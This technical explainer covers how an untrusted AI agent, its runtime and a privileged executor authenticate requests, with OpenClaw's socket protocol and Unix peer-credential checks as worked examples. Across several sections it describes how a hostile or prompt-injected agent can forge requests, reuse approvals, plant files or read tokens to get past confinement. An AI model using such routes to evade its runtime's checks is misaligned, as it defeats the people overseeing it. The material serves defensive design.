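# Authenticating requests between an untrusted AI agent, its runtime and a privileged executor

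## The agent, the runtime, the executor and the two hops between them

An AI agent is a language model together with the code that runs it in a loop. The code gives the model some text, and the model proposes an action. The model cannot open a file or send a packet by itself, so another program carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Before acting, that program must establish who sent the request (authentication), that nobody changed it on the way (integrity), and that it is not an old request sent again (freshness). Authorisation is the separate question of whether the sender is allowed to have the action done.

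One layout divides the work among three programs. The agent proposes actions. A runtime receives the proposals as structured requests, applies a policy and forwards those that pass. An executor holds the privileges over files, processes, networks or accounts and carries out the requests. The two hops are the connection between the agent and the runtime and the connection between the runtime and the executor.

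Take a user who asks an agent to correct a tax rate in a software project. The agent settles on overwriting one file, and sends the runtime this request over HTTP, the request-and-response protocol of the web:

```
{"action": "overwrite", "path": "config/tax.toml", "content": "vat = 21"}
```

The runtime parses the request, finds that its policy lets this agent write under `config/`, and passes the request to the executor through a Unix domain socket, a connection the operating system's kernel provides between two processes on the same machine. The executor writes the file and sends the result back the same way. The executor's user account has permission to write in the project directory and the agent's does not, so whether the agent can get a file there changed depends on what the executor accepts as grounds for writing.

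*Aegis OS* (2026), a system for running coding agents, contains a path with both kinds of hop. On Linux, its sandbox (a restricted environment that the kernel enforces) cuts the agent off from the network, including the proxy that the agent's traffic should pass through. A small program inside the sandbox listens on a local port and forwards the traffic to a Unix socket, and the host relays it from there to the proxy. Other agents' sockets are visible from inside the sandbox, so every connection must include a random token unique to the sandbox it comes from. Otherwise, one agent could send its traffic under another's identity.

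Names vary from paper to paper. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) uses "runtime" for the agent, the program that drives the model, and "gateway" for the part closest to the runtime as defined above.

### The OpenSSH precedent

The layout descends from privilege separation, a technique that Provos, Friedl and Honeyman described in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003). They split the server of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, into a privileged process, the monitor, and an unprivileged child that handles the network traffic. The monitor creates a connected pair of sockets and starts the child, which inherits one end. Until a user has logged in, the child runs in an empty directory under an otherwise unused user identity, so an attacker who takes it over through a bug can do very little with it.

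The child must send the monitor a request for any operation that needs privilege. The monitor keeps a table of permitted requests, which changes as the login proceeds, and terminates if it receives any other request. It also holds the server's private key and gives the child only signatures. Provos and colleagues found that, with this separation, 67.7 per cent of the lines of code, including libraries, ran without privilege, and a login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. OpenSSH has since made the separation mandatory.

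OpenSSH differs from an agent system in two ways. First, the OpenSSH child never has to prove its identity, because it starts with one end of a private socket pair that no unrelated process can join. Unrelated processes may be able to connect to a runtime that listens on a port or a named socket. Second, a login needs only a few privileged requests, which a programmer can list in advance, whereas an agent's malicious request to overwrite a file may look identical to an honest one.

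### Why the agent counts as hostile

An agent reads web pages, bug reports, invoices and source files that strangers can write. The model receives instructions and data in one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a document can redirect it, an attack called prompt injection. Commey (2026) observes in *Names Are Not Objects* that model-level defences make these attacks less successful but adaptive attackers keep getting past them, and concludes that the surrounding system must limit what an already compromised agent can do. Commey's own system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, is designed for an attacker who controls everything inside the agent's sandbox, including the code and the model.

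In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) treats the agent process in a design of this kind as fully untrusted, regardless of its model's safety training. Child agents are untrusted too, because an attacker may compromise one without compromising its parent. Fokou trusts only the engine, a single process that combines the runtime's policy checks with the executor's privileges, because its code is compiled, does not change while it runs and cannot be reached by any agent process. Fokou assumes that the adversary can put any text into the agent's context, poison its memory or direct actions at the checks themselves, but cannot run code on the host outside the agent system or alter the engine's binary.

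This caution seems right for a security boundary, even though Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every attack in Fokou's preliminary runs, with or without the engine's checks. Only a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, complied, in a brief manual test. Fokou argues that refusal is a product of training, which attackers work to defeat, and that the boundary should hold when refusal fails. Refusing a fixed list of attacks is also weak evidence of safety, since a real attacker would keep changing the attack until something worked.

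Fokou's main experiment bypassed the model and injected 280 harmful tool calls directly into the engine's checks, which blocked 277 of them in the default configuration. Because those calls never crossed the connection between agent and engine, the result measures the policy and provides no evidence about authentication.

Every such design has to trust the kernel and the executor. The kernel enforces the sandbox and carries the socket, so a subverted kernel defeats every protection above it. The executor can write the file at any time. Most designs also trust the runtime, and Ma and Schmid state that their guarantees do not hold if either the gateway or the executor is compromised. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) lists the trusted components of one system, which include the host operating system, the Python interpreter, the storage backend and the human who approves requests.

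### What an attacker can do at each hop

The attacker may be the agent itself, another process on the same machine (such as another agent) or, if the HTTP hop leaves the machine, anyone on the network path. Ma and Schmid assume that a compromised agent may fabricate requests, tamper with recipients, replay earlier authorisations, mix sessions and guess identifiers. The possibilities for the tax file are as follows.

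| Ability | On the HTTP hop | On the Unix socket hop |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonate the sender | Another process posts an overwrite request under this agent's name | Any process that can open the socket, perhaps the agent, poses as the runtime |
| Impersonate the receiver | A process that took the runtime's port first collects the agent's requests and the credentials in them | A process that put its own socket at the expected path reports success and writes nothing |
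| Alter | A proxy on the way changes `21` to `12` | A subverted runtime, or a relay between the two ends, changes the path |
| Repeat | Someone resends a captured request next week and undoes a later correction | The runtime forwards one request twice |
| Reorder | Two writes on separate connections arrive in the wrong order, and the older rate stays | The same, if the runtime opens several connections |
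| Relay | A false runtime passes the agent's genuine credential to the real one with a request of its own | A process that may open the socket forwards requests for one that may not |
| Bypass | The agent connects to the executor's socket and skips the policy | The agent changes the file without the executor |

An attacker who controls the agent doesn't need much of this, because the agent holds its own credentials and can compose a new, well-formed, properly authenticated request to put `vat = 0` in the file. Even flawless authentication would show only that this agent sent the request. The executor might then use its authority for a requester who lacks it, a failure that security researchers call the confused deputy. Authentication can still keep one agent from acting as another, keep the agent from posing as the runtime, and tie an approval to the request it was given for.

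A name inside the request does not authenticate the caller. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for approving agents' actions, says this about its own holder and session fields. A gate is also not independent if the acting agent can freely use the credential that opens it.

### Hashes, keys, nonces and connections

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short digest, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. Nobody knows a practical way to find two messages with the same SHA-256 digest, so a digest can stand for its message. But the digest carries no information about the sender. An attacker who changes `21` to `12` can compute the new digest as easily as the agent computed the old one.

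A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key *k*. The sender computes a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) over the message *m* and sends both. The receiver, who holds the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. Without *k*, an attacker cannot produce a valid tag for a new message, even after seeing many valid message-tag pairs. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so security depends on who holds the key. *PACE* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, specifies a key that only its verifier and executor share. This protocol is for distributed deployments, but the evaluated prototype ran in a single process.

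A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An executor that stores only the agent's public key can verify the agent's requests but cannot forge them.

A valid tag or signature remains valid when someone sends the same bytes again. The usual remedy is a nonce, a value used once, which the sender includes in the message before computing the tag or signature. The receiver stores the nonces it has accepted and rejects a repeat. A sequence number shows the order of messages, and a timestamp limits how long the receiver must store each nonce. *CapSeal* (2026), a broker that uses secrets on agents' behalf without revealing the secrets to them, combines all three.

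TLS, the protocol beneath HTTPS, protects a whole connection. In the opening handshake, the server presents a certificate, an authority's signed statement that a public key belongs to a name, and signs part of the exchange to show that it holds the matching private key. Both ends then derive fresh shared keys and use them to encrypt and authenticate everything that follows, including its order. In mutual TLS, the client presents a certificate too. *Agyn* (2026), a platform for running agents, issues each agent a certificate when the agent starts, and the handshake identifies the caller before any application code runs. This protection covers only one connection. A runtime that receives the overwrite request over TLS passes it to the executor on a different connection, which carries nothing from the first handshake unless the runtime adds it.

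When a process writes to a Unix domain socket, the kernel copies the bytes to the other process without interpreting them or sending them over a network. A listening socket usually has a path in the file system, and on Linux the permissions on that path limit who may connect. The kernel can also report the peer credentials, which are the user, group and process identifiers of the other end.

### The reference monitor and the ways round it

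Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof. It must always run; if the system suspends it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely. Anderson gave GCOS III, a commercial operating system, as a cautionary example. It switched off memory-bounds checking for most of its own code, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify.

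In the running example, the runtime's policy and the executor together form the reference monitor for `config/tax.toml`. Anderson's size requirement is a reason to keep the executor small and separate from a runtime that has to parse HTTP. His tamper-proofing requirement rules out a policy written in the model's instructions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a security study of agent command-line tools, explains that such a policy reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, and that text can override it.

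Authentication depends most on the requirement that the check always run. If the agent's account could write to `config/`, the agent could edit the file directly, bypassing both hops, and no signature scheme between agent and executor would prevent it. Ma and Schmid make this objection to systems that filter a tool's arguments but leave the tool available, because some harmful tools take no arguments for a filter to inspect. *Causality Laundering* (2026), which places a proxy between model and tools, claims that every call goes through its checks, but only in a deployment with no alternative path.

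Designers close the other paths at the agent or at the resource. *Kairos* (2026) puts the agent behind an isolation layer whose only channel is the monitored one, so coverage no longer depends on which actions the agent declares. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) has cloud interfaces reject any change that arrives without the broker's credentials. Fokou adds a test before the first model call, in which the agent process tries to write a file on the host, read another, open a forbidden network connection and reach the engine through the kernel's process listing. The system refuses to start if any attempt succeeds. This test catches a misconfigured sandbox only if the fault opens one of the paths it tries. Provos and colleagues acknowledged a similar gap in 2003: the unprivileged child process could still open local network connections and exploit services that trusted its address.

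Some paths are indirect. Commey cites seven disclosed escapes from coding agents' confinement. In most of them, the sandbox stayed intact, but the agent planted a file that a tool outside the sandbox later executed. The executor could write such a file while carrying out an authentic request that policy had approved.

Anderson's concept assumes that every user is positively identified at all times and that communications between users and the system are properly protected. Anderson expected existing technology to provide both. When an agent takes the user's place, the two hops have to provide them.

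## What each end must know about the other

When the executor receives a request to overwrite `config/tax.toml`, "authentication" can mean establishing that the runtime exists, that the runtime was trying to contact the executor, or that the runtime sent exactly these bytes once. A list of a protocol's messages does not show which of these the protocol provides. InformIT's *Expressing Security Protocol Goals* illustrates this with the Yahalom protocol, a textbook example. The protocol's designers expect it to authenticate each participant to the other, but someone has to write that goal down separately before anyone can check it.

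### Lowe's four levels

*A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (Lowe, 1997) defines four levels of authentication, each stronger than the one before. Each level specifies what one party may conclude when it completes a run (one execution of the protocol). Here the executor has just completed a run, apparently with the runtime.

*Aliveness* means only that the runtime has taken part in the protocol at some time, possibly with another party. Suppose the runtime opens every connection with a signed greeting, and the executor trusts any connection that begins with one. The agent connects to the runtime, receives a greeting, copies it to the executor's socket and adds a request to write `vat = 0`. The executor trusts this connection because the runtime did sign the greeting, even though the agent is at the other end.

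*Weak agreement* also requires that the runtime believed it was running the protocol with this executor. If each greeting names the intended partner, the agent can no longer use the one it collected. But the two ends may still disagree about everything else. For example, a relay between them can pass on a correctly addressed greeting, then change `21` to `12` in the request that follows.

*Non-injective agreement* means that the runtime took part with this executor, in the role the executor expected, and that both have the same values for a stated set of data. If the set contains the action, the path and the content, the relay fails. The role matters when both ends use the same key, because an attacker could otherwise send one end's own message back to it as if it came from the other. An attacker can still replay a request, because the executor may complete fifty runs for a single run of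 the runtime. A captured request to write `vat = 21` can therefore undo a later correction.

*Injective agreement* adds that each run of the executor corresponds to a different run of the runtime. Proofs about protocols often express the last two levels with two kinds of event. Running(*R*, *E*, *m*) marks the point where the runtime *R* starts a run with the executor *E* on the data *m*, and Commit(*E*, *R*, *m*) marks the point where *E* accepts. At every moment of every possible execution:

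```
non-injective:  if Commit(E, R, m) has occurred, Running(R, E, m) occurred before it
injective:      number of Commit(E, R, m)  <=  number of Running(R, E, m)
```

The second line does not forbid two identical actions. A user may want to append the same text to a file twice. The runtime then starts two runs, and the executor may accept both requests. An executor that refused any request it had seen before would wrongly reject the second one. Each message therefore needs something, such as a nonce, that lets the executor distinguish a second request from a copy of the first.

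Even injective agreement sets no time limit. A protocol can meet all the definitions above and still let an attacker intercept the request, hold it for a week and then deliver it for the first time. Lowe treats recentness as a condition that a designer can add to any of the levels.

A designer also has to choose carefully which data the two ends must agree on. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) records an omission in OpenClaw, an open-source system through which an agent can run commands on its user's machines. One gateway may control several of these machines, which OpenClaw calls nodes. An approval for a command on one node did not include that node's identity, so someone could reuse it on another node under the same gateway. The advisory rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.9 out of 10. In Lowe's terms, the set of agreed data lacked the recipient, so even a perfect signature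 over the remaining fields would not have prevented this reuse.

### Why each end needs its own guarantee

Each of Lowe's definitions gives one party a guarantee about the other. Checking the tag on a request gives the executor a guarantee about the runtime, but not the reverse. Mutual authentication requires a second guarantee in the opposite direction, with its own set of data.

If the runtime has no guarantee that it is talking to the real executor, a false one can collect whatever the requests contain. A request involving the tax file reveals little, but a request to run a program may include a database password in the program's environment. A tag on the request doesn't prevent this, because it protects the text against change but doesn't hide it.

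A false executor can also invent results. It can report a write it never made, or a failure that did not happen, so that the runtime tries again. False results from read requests are more dangerous because they go back to the model as text. A false executor can return a "file" full of planted instructions and take over an agent that had been behaving properly. An executor's replies therefore need as much protection as the requests sent to it, even though the replies carry no authority.

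On the HTTP hop, ordinary TLS authenticates in one direction only, because only the server presents a certificate. The agent can tell that it has reached the runtime, but the runtime cannot distinguish this agent from any other program that connects. The agent therefore doesn't obtain even weak agreement, which requires the runtime to be running the protocol apparently with this agent. One-way versions of agreement drop only this requirement and describe ordinary HTTPS better than Lowe's original definitions do.

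### What a name is worth when the agent is hostile

These guarantees hold for a partner that follows the protocol and keeps its key to itself, which the runtime can't assume of the agent.

A valid tag under an agent's key shows only that something able to use the key produced the request. If the launcher, the program that sets up the sandbox and starts the agent, gave that key to only one sandbox, the tag identifies the sandbox. The sender could be the agent's loop, a test script the agent ran, or a package it installed. The runtime may also be unable to distinguish an agent from its sub-agents. *Ring-0 by Default* reports experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, in which sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions. If they also inherit the key, the tag doesn't show whether the parent or a sub-agent sent the request.

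Once the runtime knows which sandbox sent a request, it can apply the right policy, count usage against the right budget and trace damage to a task. It can also revoke one agent's key without interrupting the other agents, and refuse to let one agent use another's approval. This works even if the agent is dishonest, as long as each key stays in its own sandbox. A hostile agent that can send data out could give its key to an accomplice, and a runtime that checked only the key would then mistake the accomplice for the agent.

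A valid tag is not evidence of the intention behind a request. Attaching the user's instruction does not solve this, because the agent's record of what the user wanted can be forged. In the *Ring-0 by Default* experiments, all three tools loaded a forged transcript record as a message from the user when they resumed a saved session. If an action needs the user's consent, that consent has to reach the runtime through a channel the agent cannot write to.

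### The first credential

A program usually obtains a credential by presenting an earlier one, so it must receive the first one some other way. An agent gets its first credential from the launcher, which has just created the agent's sandbox and can already identify it. There are several ways to turn this identification into something the runtime can check, and they differ mostly in who else can obtain the result.

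The launcher can create a connected pair of sockets, give one end to the runtime and let the agent inherit the other, as OpenSSH does with its unprivileged child. This leaves no secret to steal from a file or log. But programs that the agent starts may also inherit the connection, unless the agent's code marks it to close when a new program is executed. On Linux, a process with the right to debug the agent can copy the connection, and a hostile agent can pass it to another process. This method also doesn't work for an agent on another machine, and the connection is lost when the agent's process exits, so every restart has to go through the launcher.

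An environment variable is the easiest place to put the secret, but probably the worst of the common choices. Every program the agent starts receives a copy by default, including test suites and installation scripts from third-party packages. On Linux, other processes running as the same user can normally read a process's initial variables through `/proc`. Variables also end up in crash reports and the output of diagnostic commands. If the agent runs such a command, the secret enters the model's context, and the agent may then send it to the model's provider or repeat it in a bug report.

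The launcher can set a file's permissions to Unix mode `0600`, so that only its owner can read it. This keeps out other users, except the administrator, but not other processes run by the same user. On a developer's laptop, those may include every agent, editor and script. A rule in the agent's file-reading tool will not fix this. *Ring-0 by Default* found that a write refused by the file tool succeeded through the shell, because the check was in the tool and not in the process. To keep the file from other agents, the launcher has to give each agent its own user account or a sandbox in which the other agents' files do not appear.

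The fourth way uses a key pair. The agent's side generates it inside the new sandbox, and the launcher passes the public key to the runtime along with the sandbox's identity, a step called enrolment. The private key never leaves the sandbox, and the public key doesn't need to be secret. However, the runtime's list of public keys must be protected from unauthorized changes, because anyone who can write to it can add or replace an agent. During enrolment, the runtime should also ask the agent to sign a fresh value to show that it holds the private key. If the launcher generates the pair instead, it must again choose between an environment variable and a file to send the private key into the sandbox.

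Using a key pair does not by itself stop other code in the sandbox from reading the private key. To prevent this, a designer can keep the key in a separate process that signs on request and never releases the key. An attacker inside the sandbox could then obtain signatures during the attack, but could not copy the key and use it later from elsewhere. This is a considerable improvement for an agent that may read one poisoned web page and be replaced an hour later.

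### Shared secrets and signatures

Suppose the tax file contains `vat = 0` one morning, and the log holds a request for that change with a valid tag. If the tag is a MAC under a secret that the agent shares with the runtime, either of them could have made it. The runtime can rule out having made the tag itself, so the MAC is enough when the runtime decides whether to accept the request. But an auditor cannot later tell whether a malicious agent sent the request or the runtime forged it, and showing the auditor the key only adds another party who could have made the tag.

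The runtime and the executor hold only the agent's public key, so neither can produce a signature that requires its private key. The auditor can therefore attribute a signed request to the agent's sandbox, provided that the private key stayed there and the enrolment was sound. This advantage over shared secrets matters more as the number of parties grows. If ten agents share one secret with the runtime, any of them can pose as any other. Giving each agent a separate secret prevents that, but a thief who copies the runtime's key store can still pose as all ten. If the store holds only public keys, the thief cannot use them to forge requests.

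A MAC is simpler than a signature for a single socket between two programs that trust each other, where attribution may not matter to anyone. The two ends should use a different key for each direction, or include the direction in the tagged text, so that nobody can reflect a message back to its sender. Signatures are worth the extra complexity when the executor should verify the agent's request itself instead of relying on the runtime.

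### OpenClaw's exec-host protocol

OpenClaw has a working MAC-based protocol. On macOS, an agent's commands pass through the gateway to the node host service, a background program, over a WebSocket, which is a two-way connection that begins as an HTTP request. The service forwards them to the OpenClaw app over a Unix domain socket. macOS grants rights such as screen recording to individual signed apps, and OpenClaw keeps those rights in this app. The app asks the user if necessary, runs the command and returns the output. On this second hop, the service acts as the runtime and the app as the executor.

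Both ends hold a secret token. In a copy of the client's source code from May 2026, the client turns the request into a string, generates 16 random bytes as a nonce and reads the clock. It then computes an HMAC-SHA256 tag, a MAC built from SHA-256, with the token as the key:

```
hmac = HMAC-SHA256(token, nonce ":" ts ":" requestJson)
```

The client sends the tag and the other fields as one line of text. It never sends the token over the socket, so a fake app cannot collect it from there.

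OpenClaw's *fix(macos): harden exec approval socket auth*, a code change made after version 2026.3.13, shows the order in which the app checks a request. The app first rejects the request if its timestamp is too old, then computes the tag itself and compares the result with the tag it received. Before the change, it used an ordinary string comparison, which may stop at the first wrong character. Tiny differences in timing could then reveal how much of a guessed tag was correct. The new comparison immediately rejects a tag of the wrong length and otherwise checks every character.

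| Field | Does the tag cover it? | What the app can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | No | Nothing, since a relay could change it |
| `id` | No | Nothing; the app copies it into the reply |
| `nonce` | Yes | A token holder chose it; it stops repeats only if the app remembers it |
| `ts` | Yes | A token holder claims to have written the request at this time |
| Command, directory and environment, in `requestJson` | Yes | Nobody without the token has changed them |
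| `agentId` and `sessionKey`, in `requestJson` | Yes | A token holder claims to act for this agent and session |
| `approvalDecision`, in `requestJson` | Yes | A token holder claims that someone approved the command |
| Name of the intended app | Absent | The request is for any app with this token |

A valid tag doesn't prove that the claims in the table are true. A client could write "allow-always" in the approval field without asking anyone, and the tag would still be valid. The effect of that false approval would depend on how the app uses the field. According to the current documentation, the app checks the policy again before it starts a command.

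In Lowe's terms, the app gets non-injective agreement on the nonce, the time and the request text with an honest holder of the token, and the time limit adds some recentness. OpenClaw's design plan suggested a limit of about 10 seconds. The agreement may not be injective. In the client code the app issues no challenge, although the documentation calls the scheme "challenge/response". In a true challenge-response exchange, the verifier chooses the nonce and can tell from it that the answer is new. Here the client chooses it, so the app would have to record the nonces it has accepted. Neither the code change nor the documentation mentions such a record. Without one, an attacker who captured a request could make the app run the command again until the time limit expired.

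In the other direction, the protocol provides no cryptographic guarantee, not even aliveness. The May 2026 client reads lines from the socket until it finds one of type `exec-res`, which it accepts as the answer. It checks no tag and doesn't compare the reply's `id` with the one it sent. Comparing the `id` would add little, because the client sends one request per connection and a false app could copy the `id` from the request. The missing tag matters more, because any process that managed to put its own socket at the expected path could report that a command had succeeded. The current documentation lists file permissions, the token, a check of the client's user identity, the HMAC and the time limit on requests, but no tag on replies. On that description, the client still relies on the file system to connect it to the right program.

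OpenClaw has improved how the client handles a missing answer. In the May code, a connection error, a timeout and a malformed reply all produced the same empty result, so the caller couldn't tell whether a command had run or had never reached the app. The current documentation distinguishes requests the client could not submit from requests whose outcome is unknown, and it rules out rerunning a request locally when its outcome is unknown.

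OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes callers authenticated by the gateway as trusted operators. It presents the approvals as a way to reduce accidental execution, and explicitly not as a boundary between users. The socket's protections are reasonable under that model but weak against an agent that runs under the same user account with an unrestricted shell. Such an agent passes the user check, and it can read the token from the local credential store and compute valid tags. It can already run ordinary commands, but with the token it could also ask the app to run commands with the app's rights to the screen and microphone, except where the app's policy or prompts still refuse.

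A second OpenClaw socket shows the risk of one-way authentication. A command-line tool uses it to configure the app, and some of the tool's requests contain a password or an access token. The requests carry the same kind of tag, with a 15-second limit, but the tag doesn't encrypt them. A fake app listening on the socket would therefore be able to read these secrets, unless the tool checks the app in a way the documentation doesn't mention. For a third socket, which controls the Mac's user interface, OpenClaw requires more than a secret from a file. The client must be a particular program signed by an approved developer. An agent can't acquire that identity by reading the user's files, although it may still be able to get the genuine program to act for it.

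## Identifying the peer on a Unix domain socket

OpenClaw's client relies on file permissions and a check of the user identity to reach the right app. Neither needs a secret key, because the kernel enforces the permissions and supplies the identity. The kernel can do this because it creates every local connection itself, and a process can write to a connection only if it holds one of the ends. But a program that relies on the kernel has to know exactly what information the kernel provides and when that information was correct.

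### Who can open the socket

When a server on Linux binds its socket to a path, a client needs write permission on the socket file to connect, according to Linux man-pages' *unix* (2026), and the permissions of the surrounding directory apply too. In the tax example, the executor could run under its own account and set up its socket like this:

```
drwxr-x---  executor  runtime  /run/executor
srw-rw----  executor  runtime  /run/executor/exec.sock
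```

Members of the group `runtime` can connect to the socket, but the agent cannot because its account is not in that group. Only the executor's account and the administrator can create or delete files in the socket's directory, so no one else can put a different socket at that path.

The kernel checks these permissions only when a client connects, so removing an account from the group leaves its open connections working. A new socket file starts with every permission except those that the server's umask, its mask for new files, removes. The server should restrict the file before it starts to listen, because a client that connected before the restriction would keep its connection. The directory's permissions are more dependable, because some older BSD systems ignore those on the socket file itself. Linux man-pages says portable programs should not rely on the socket file's permissions for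 security.

Linux also offers abstract sockets, whose names do not appear in the file system. Permissions do not apply to them, so changing their owner or mode has no effect. Dileo (2020) explains in *Technical Advisory* that an abstract name belongs to a network namespace, which the kernel uses to give a container its own view of the network. Any process in the same namespace can try to connect, so the server has to check every caller itself. When the server closes the socket, the name disappears and another process can take it.

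### What the kernel reports about the caller

Permission to connect shows only that the caller belongs to an allowed group. The executor can ask the kernel for more.

| Mechanism | What it reports | When the report was true |
|---|---|---|
| `SO_PEERCRED` (Linux) | Process, user and group numbers | When the client connected, the server began to listen, or a process created the socket pair |
| `SCM_CREDENTIALS` (Linux) | The same three numbers, attached to a message | When the process sent that message |
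| `SO_PEERPIDFD` (Linux 6.5 and later) | A handle on the process that `SO_PEERCRED` names | The same moment as for `SO_PEERCRED`, but the handle keeps referring to that process |
| `LOCAL_PEERCRED` (macOS) | Effective user number and list of groups | When the client connected or the server began to listen |
| Audit token (macOS) | User, group and process numbers, with a version number | While the process still has the same version number |

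`SO_PEERCRED` can be out of date by the time the executor reads it. Suppose a launcher connects to the executor as the administrator (user 0), switches to the agent's account and starts the agent, which inherits the connection. The executor still gets user 0, because the launcher was user 0 when it connected. Similarly, if the launcher creates a socket pair, each end reports the launcher as its peer, even after the launcher has given the ends to two other programs.

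`SCM_CREDENTIALS` describes the sender of a particular message, so it can reveal that a different process is now using the connection. The receiver has to enable it. If the sender specifies nothing, the kernel fills in the sender's process ID, real user ID and real group ID. A sender may instead specify its effective or saved user and group IDs. The kernel rejects any value that isn't the sender's own, except that a process with `CAP_SETUID` may specify any user ID, and one with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` may specify the ID of any existing process. The credentials identify the process that sent the message, even if another process composed it. If the agent can make a more privileged program print the agent's text into a connection, the text arrives with that program's credentials.

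### Reused process numbers

Linux assigns process numbers in order and starts again from the bottom when it runs out, as swick explains in *On the Usefulness of SO_PEERPIDFD*. Suppose process 4120 connects to the executor and then exits. If the executor looks up 4120 under `/proc` to find out which program connected, it may find an unrelated process that has since received the same number. Slides from Kernel Recipes (2025), a conference for kernel developers, list vulnerabilities from 2014 and 2019 where this mattered. An executor that only compares user numbers avoids the problem, because the kernel recorded the user number with the connection and does not look it up again.

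`SO_PEERPIDFD` returns a pidfd, a file descriptor that refers to one process and never to a later process that reuses its PID. Miller's *Merge branch 'SCM_PIDFD-SCM_PEERPIDFD'* records the discussion that led to it. A client could already create a pidfd for itself and send it, but the receiver would have to verify that the pidfd referred to the client. Lennart Poettering, one of the developers, added that every existing protocol would need an extra field. With the new option, the receiver gets the pidfd from the kernel, and the client doesn't have to do anything. Boccassi later adopted it in D-Bus, the message service of Linux desktops.

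The first version could not return a handle for a process that had already exited. Brauner removed that restriction in *net, pidfs*. A related change by Brauner (2025) lets the kernel pin the process when it records the credentials, while the process is certainly alive.

The executor must still read whatever it needs under `/proc` before it uses the handle to confirm that the process hasn't exited. If the process still exists at that point, the kernel cannot have given its PID to another process during the reading.

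Even a pidfd doesn't establish which program the peer is running, because a Linux process keeps its number and its pidfd when it replaces its program. Biederman (2020) made a similar objection in *Re: SO_PEERCRED and pidfd*, before the option existed. A process can change what its `/proc/<pid>/exe` link points to, so a server that trusts callers by the path of their executable can misidentify them even if no process number is reused. Biederman asked for a case where the race mattered and trusting a process number made sense. The alternative he knew of was to hand out trusted sockets at the start, and he was not certain anything much better existed.

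On macOS, Apple's *bsd/man/man4/unix.4* describes `LOCAL_PEERCRED`, which gives the peer's user and groups but no process number. The audit token includes the process number and a version number that changes when the process starts a different program. HackTricks' *macOS PID Reuse* warns that a service using XPC, Apple's system for messages between programs, is open to attack if it checks the process number instead of the audit token. The same warning applies to a check like OpenClaw's, which requires a client program signed by an approved developer, because a server that looks up the signature by process number may examine a different program from the one that sent the request.

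### User namespaces and shared accounts

A user namespace maps the user numbers inside a container to different ones outside it, and the kernel translates a peer's number for the process that asks. A container's administrator, user 0 inside, may therefore be user 1000 to an executor outside. If the container has no user namespace of its own, its user 0 is also user 0 on the host, even if the container software has removed most of an administrator's rights. An executor inside a user namespace may see many different outside users as 65534, the number Linux normally gives for a user with no mapping, so if it authorises user 65534, it authorises all of them.

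A more common problem is that agents share an account, so the kernel reports the same user ID for all of them. Commey sets the socket to mode `0600` but still authenticates each request, because any process running as the same user can connect. Different process IDs show that two connections came from different processes, but linking each process to an agent requires a record that the launcher made when it started them.

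The simplest solution is to give each agent its own account. On systems with a mandatory access control module such as SELinux, the executor can also use `SO_PEERSEC` to read the peer's security label, which can differ between processes of the same user. According to an older edition of Linux man-pages' *unix*, this is by default the label of the process that created the peer's socket, so it can also be wrong for a process that inherited the socket. Another possibility is Landlock, a Linux facility that programs use to restrict themselves. It gives each sandbox a number that stays unique until the machine restarts, and one intended use of this number is to check whether a process is in a particular sandbox (Landlock, 2025).

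A sandbox can also keep a program away from a socket it has no reason to use. One of the disclosed incidents that Commey reproduced involved the socket of a privileged local daemon and affected Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The attack succeeded against a list of permitted tools, but failed when the program that the agent had started ran in a sandbox with no network access. It also failed against Commey's own system. That system also prevents the programs it starts from connecting back to its socket, so an agent can't use one of them as an intermediary.

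### How the client checks the server

The runtime can use the same options to identify the executor. On the client's side, `SO_PEERCRED` gives the identity of the process that called `listen`. Before sending a request, the runtime should check that the user ID matches the executor's account and close the connection if it doesn't.

This check matters most when another process has created the socket first. Binding fails if a file already exists at the path, so the real executor may be unable to start while clients connect to the false one. Servers commonly delete any file at the path before binding, because a crashed server may have left one behind. This is safe in a directory that only the executor can write to, but it may fail in a shared directory such as `/tmp`, where Linux normally prevents one user from deleting another's files. If several accounts can delete files in the directory, any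 of them can replace the socket while the executor is running. Existing connections stay with the executor, but new ones go to the replacement.

The user check rejects a false server only if it runs under a different account from the executor's. The check can also reject or misidentify a genuine server, because service managers often open a socket and then start the server, which inherits it. The client then sees the identity of the service manager, usually user 0, instead of the server's. A client that accepts user 0 to allow for this will also accept a false server running as user 0, so the socket's directory has to keep out other processes running as that user.

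### snapd and containerd

In two well-known vulnerabilities, now fixed, the kernel reported the caller correctly and the server still gave a privilege to the wrong one.

snapd is the service that manages snap packages on Ubuntu, and it reserves some requests on its socket for privileged callers. According to Ubuntu's *Snap Socket Parsing* (2019), versions 2.28 to 2.37 incorrectly validated and parsed the remote socket address when deciding whether to allow a request. A local attacker could thereby become administrator. The peer's credentials were part of the text that snapd parsed. The changelog entry by Strandboge (2019), in *This bug was fixed in the package snapd*, shows that the missing check was strict validation of this text, which the repair added. An executor can avoid such a mistake by storing the user number as a number, separately from anything the client supplies. Ubuntu's *CVE-2019-7304*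 (2019) gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

containerd, the program that runs containers for Docker, had a different problem. It starts a helper process for each container and sends it commands over a socket, which at the time was an abstract one. Karp (2020), in *CVE-2020-15257*, reports that the helper only checked that the caller's effective user number was 0. A container that shared the host's network namespace could reach the socket, and if it ran as user 0 without a user namespace, it passed the check. The helper could start processes with far more privilege than the container had. What the helper failed to check was whether the caller was containerd or merely some process with the same user number.

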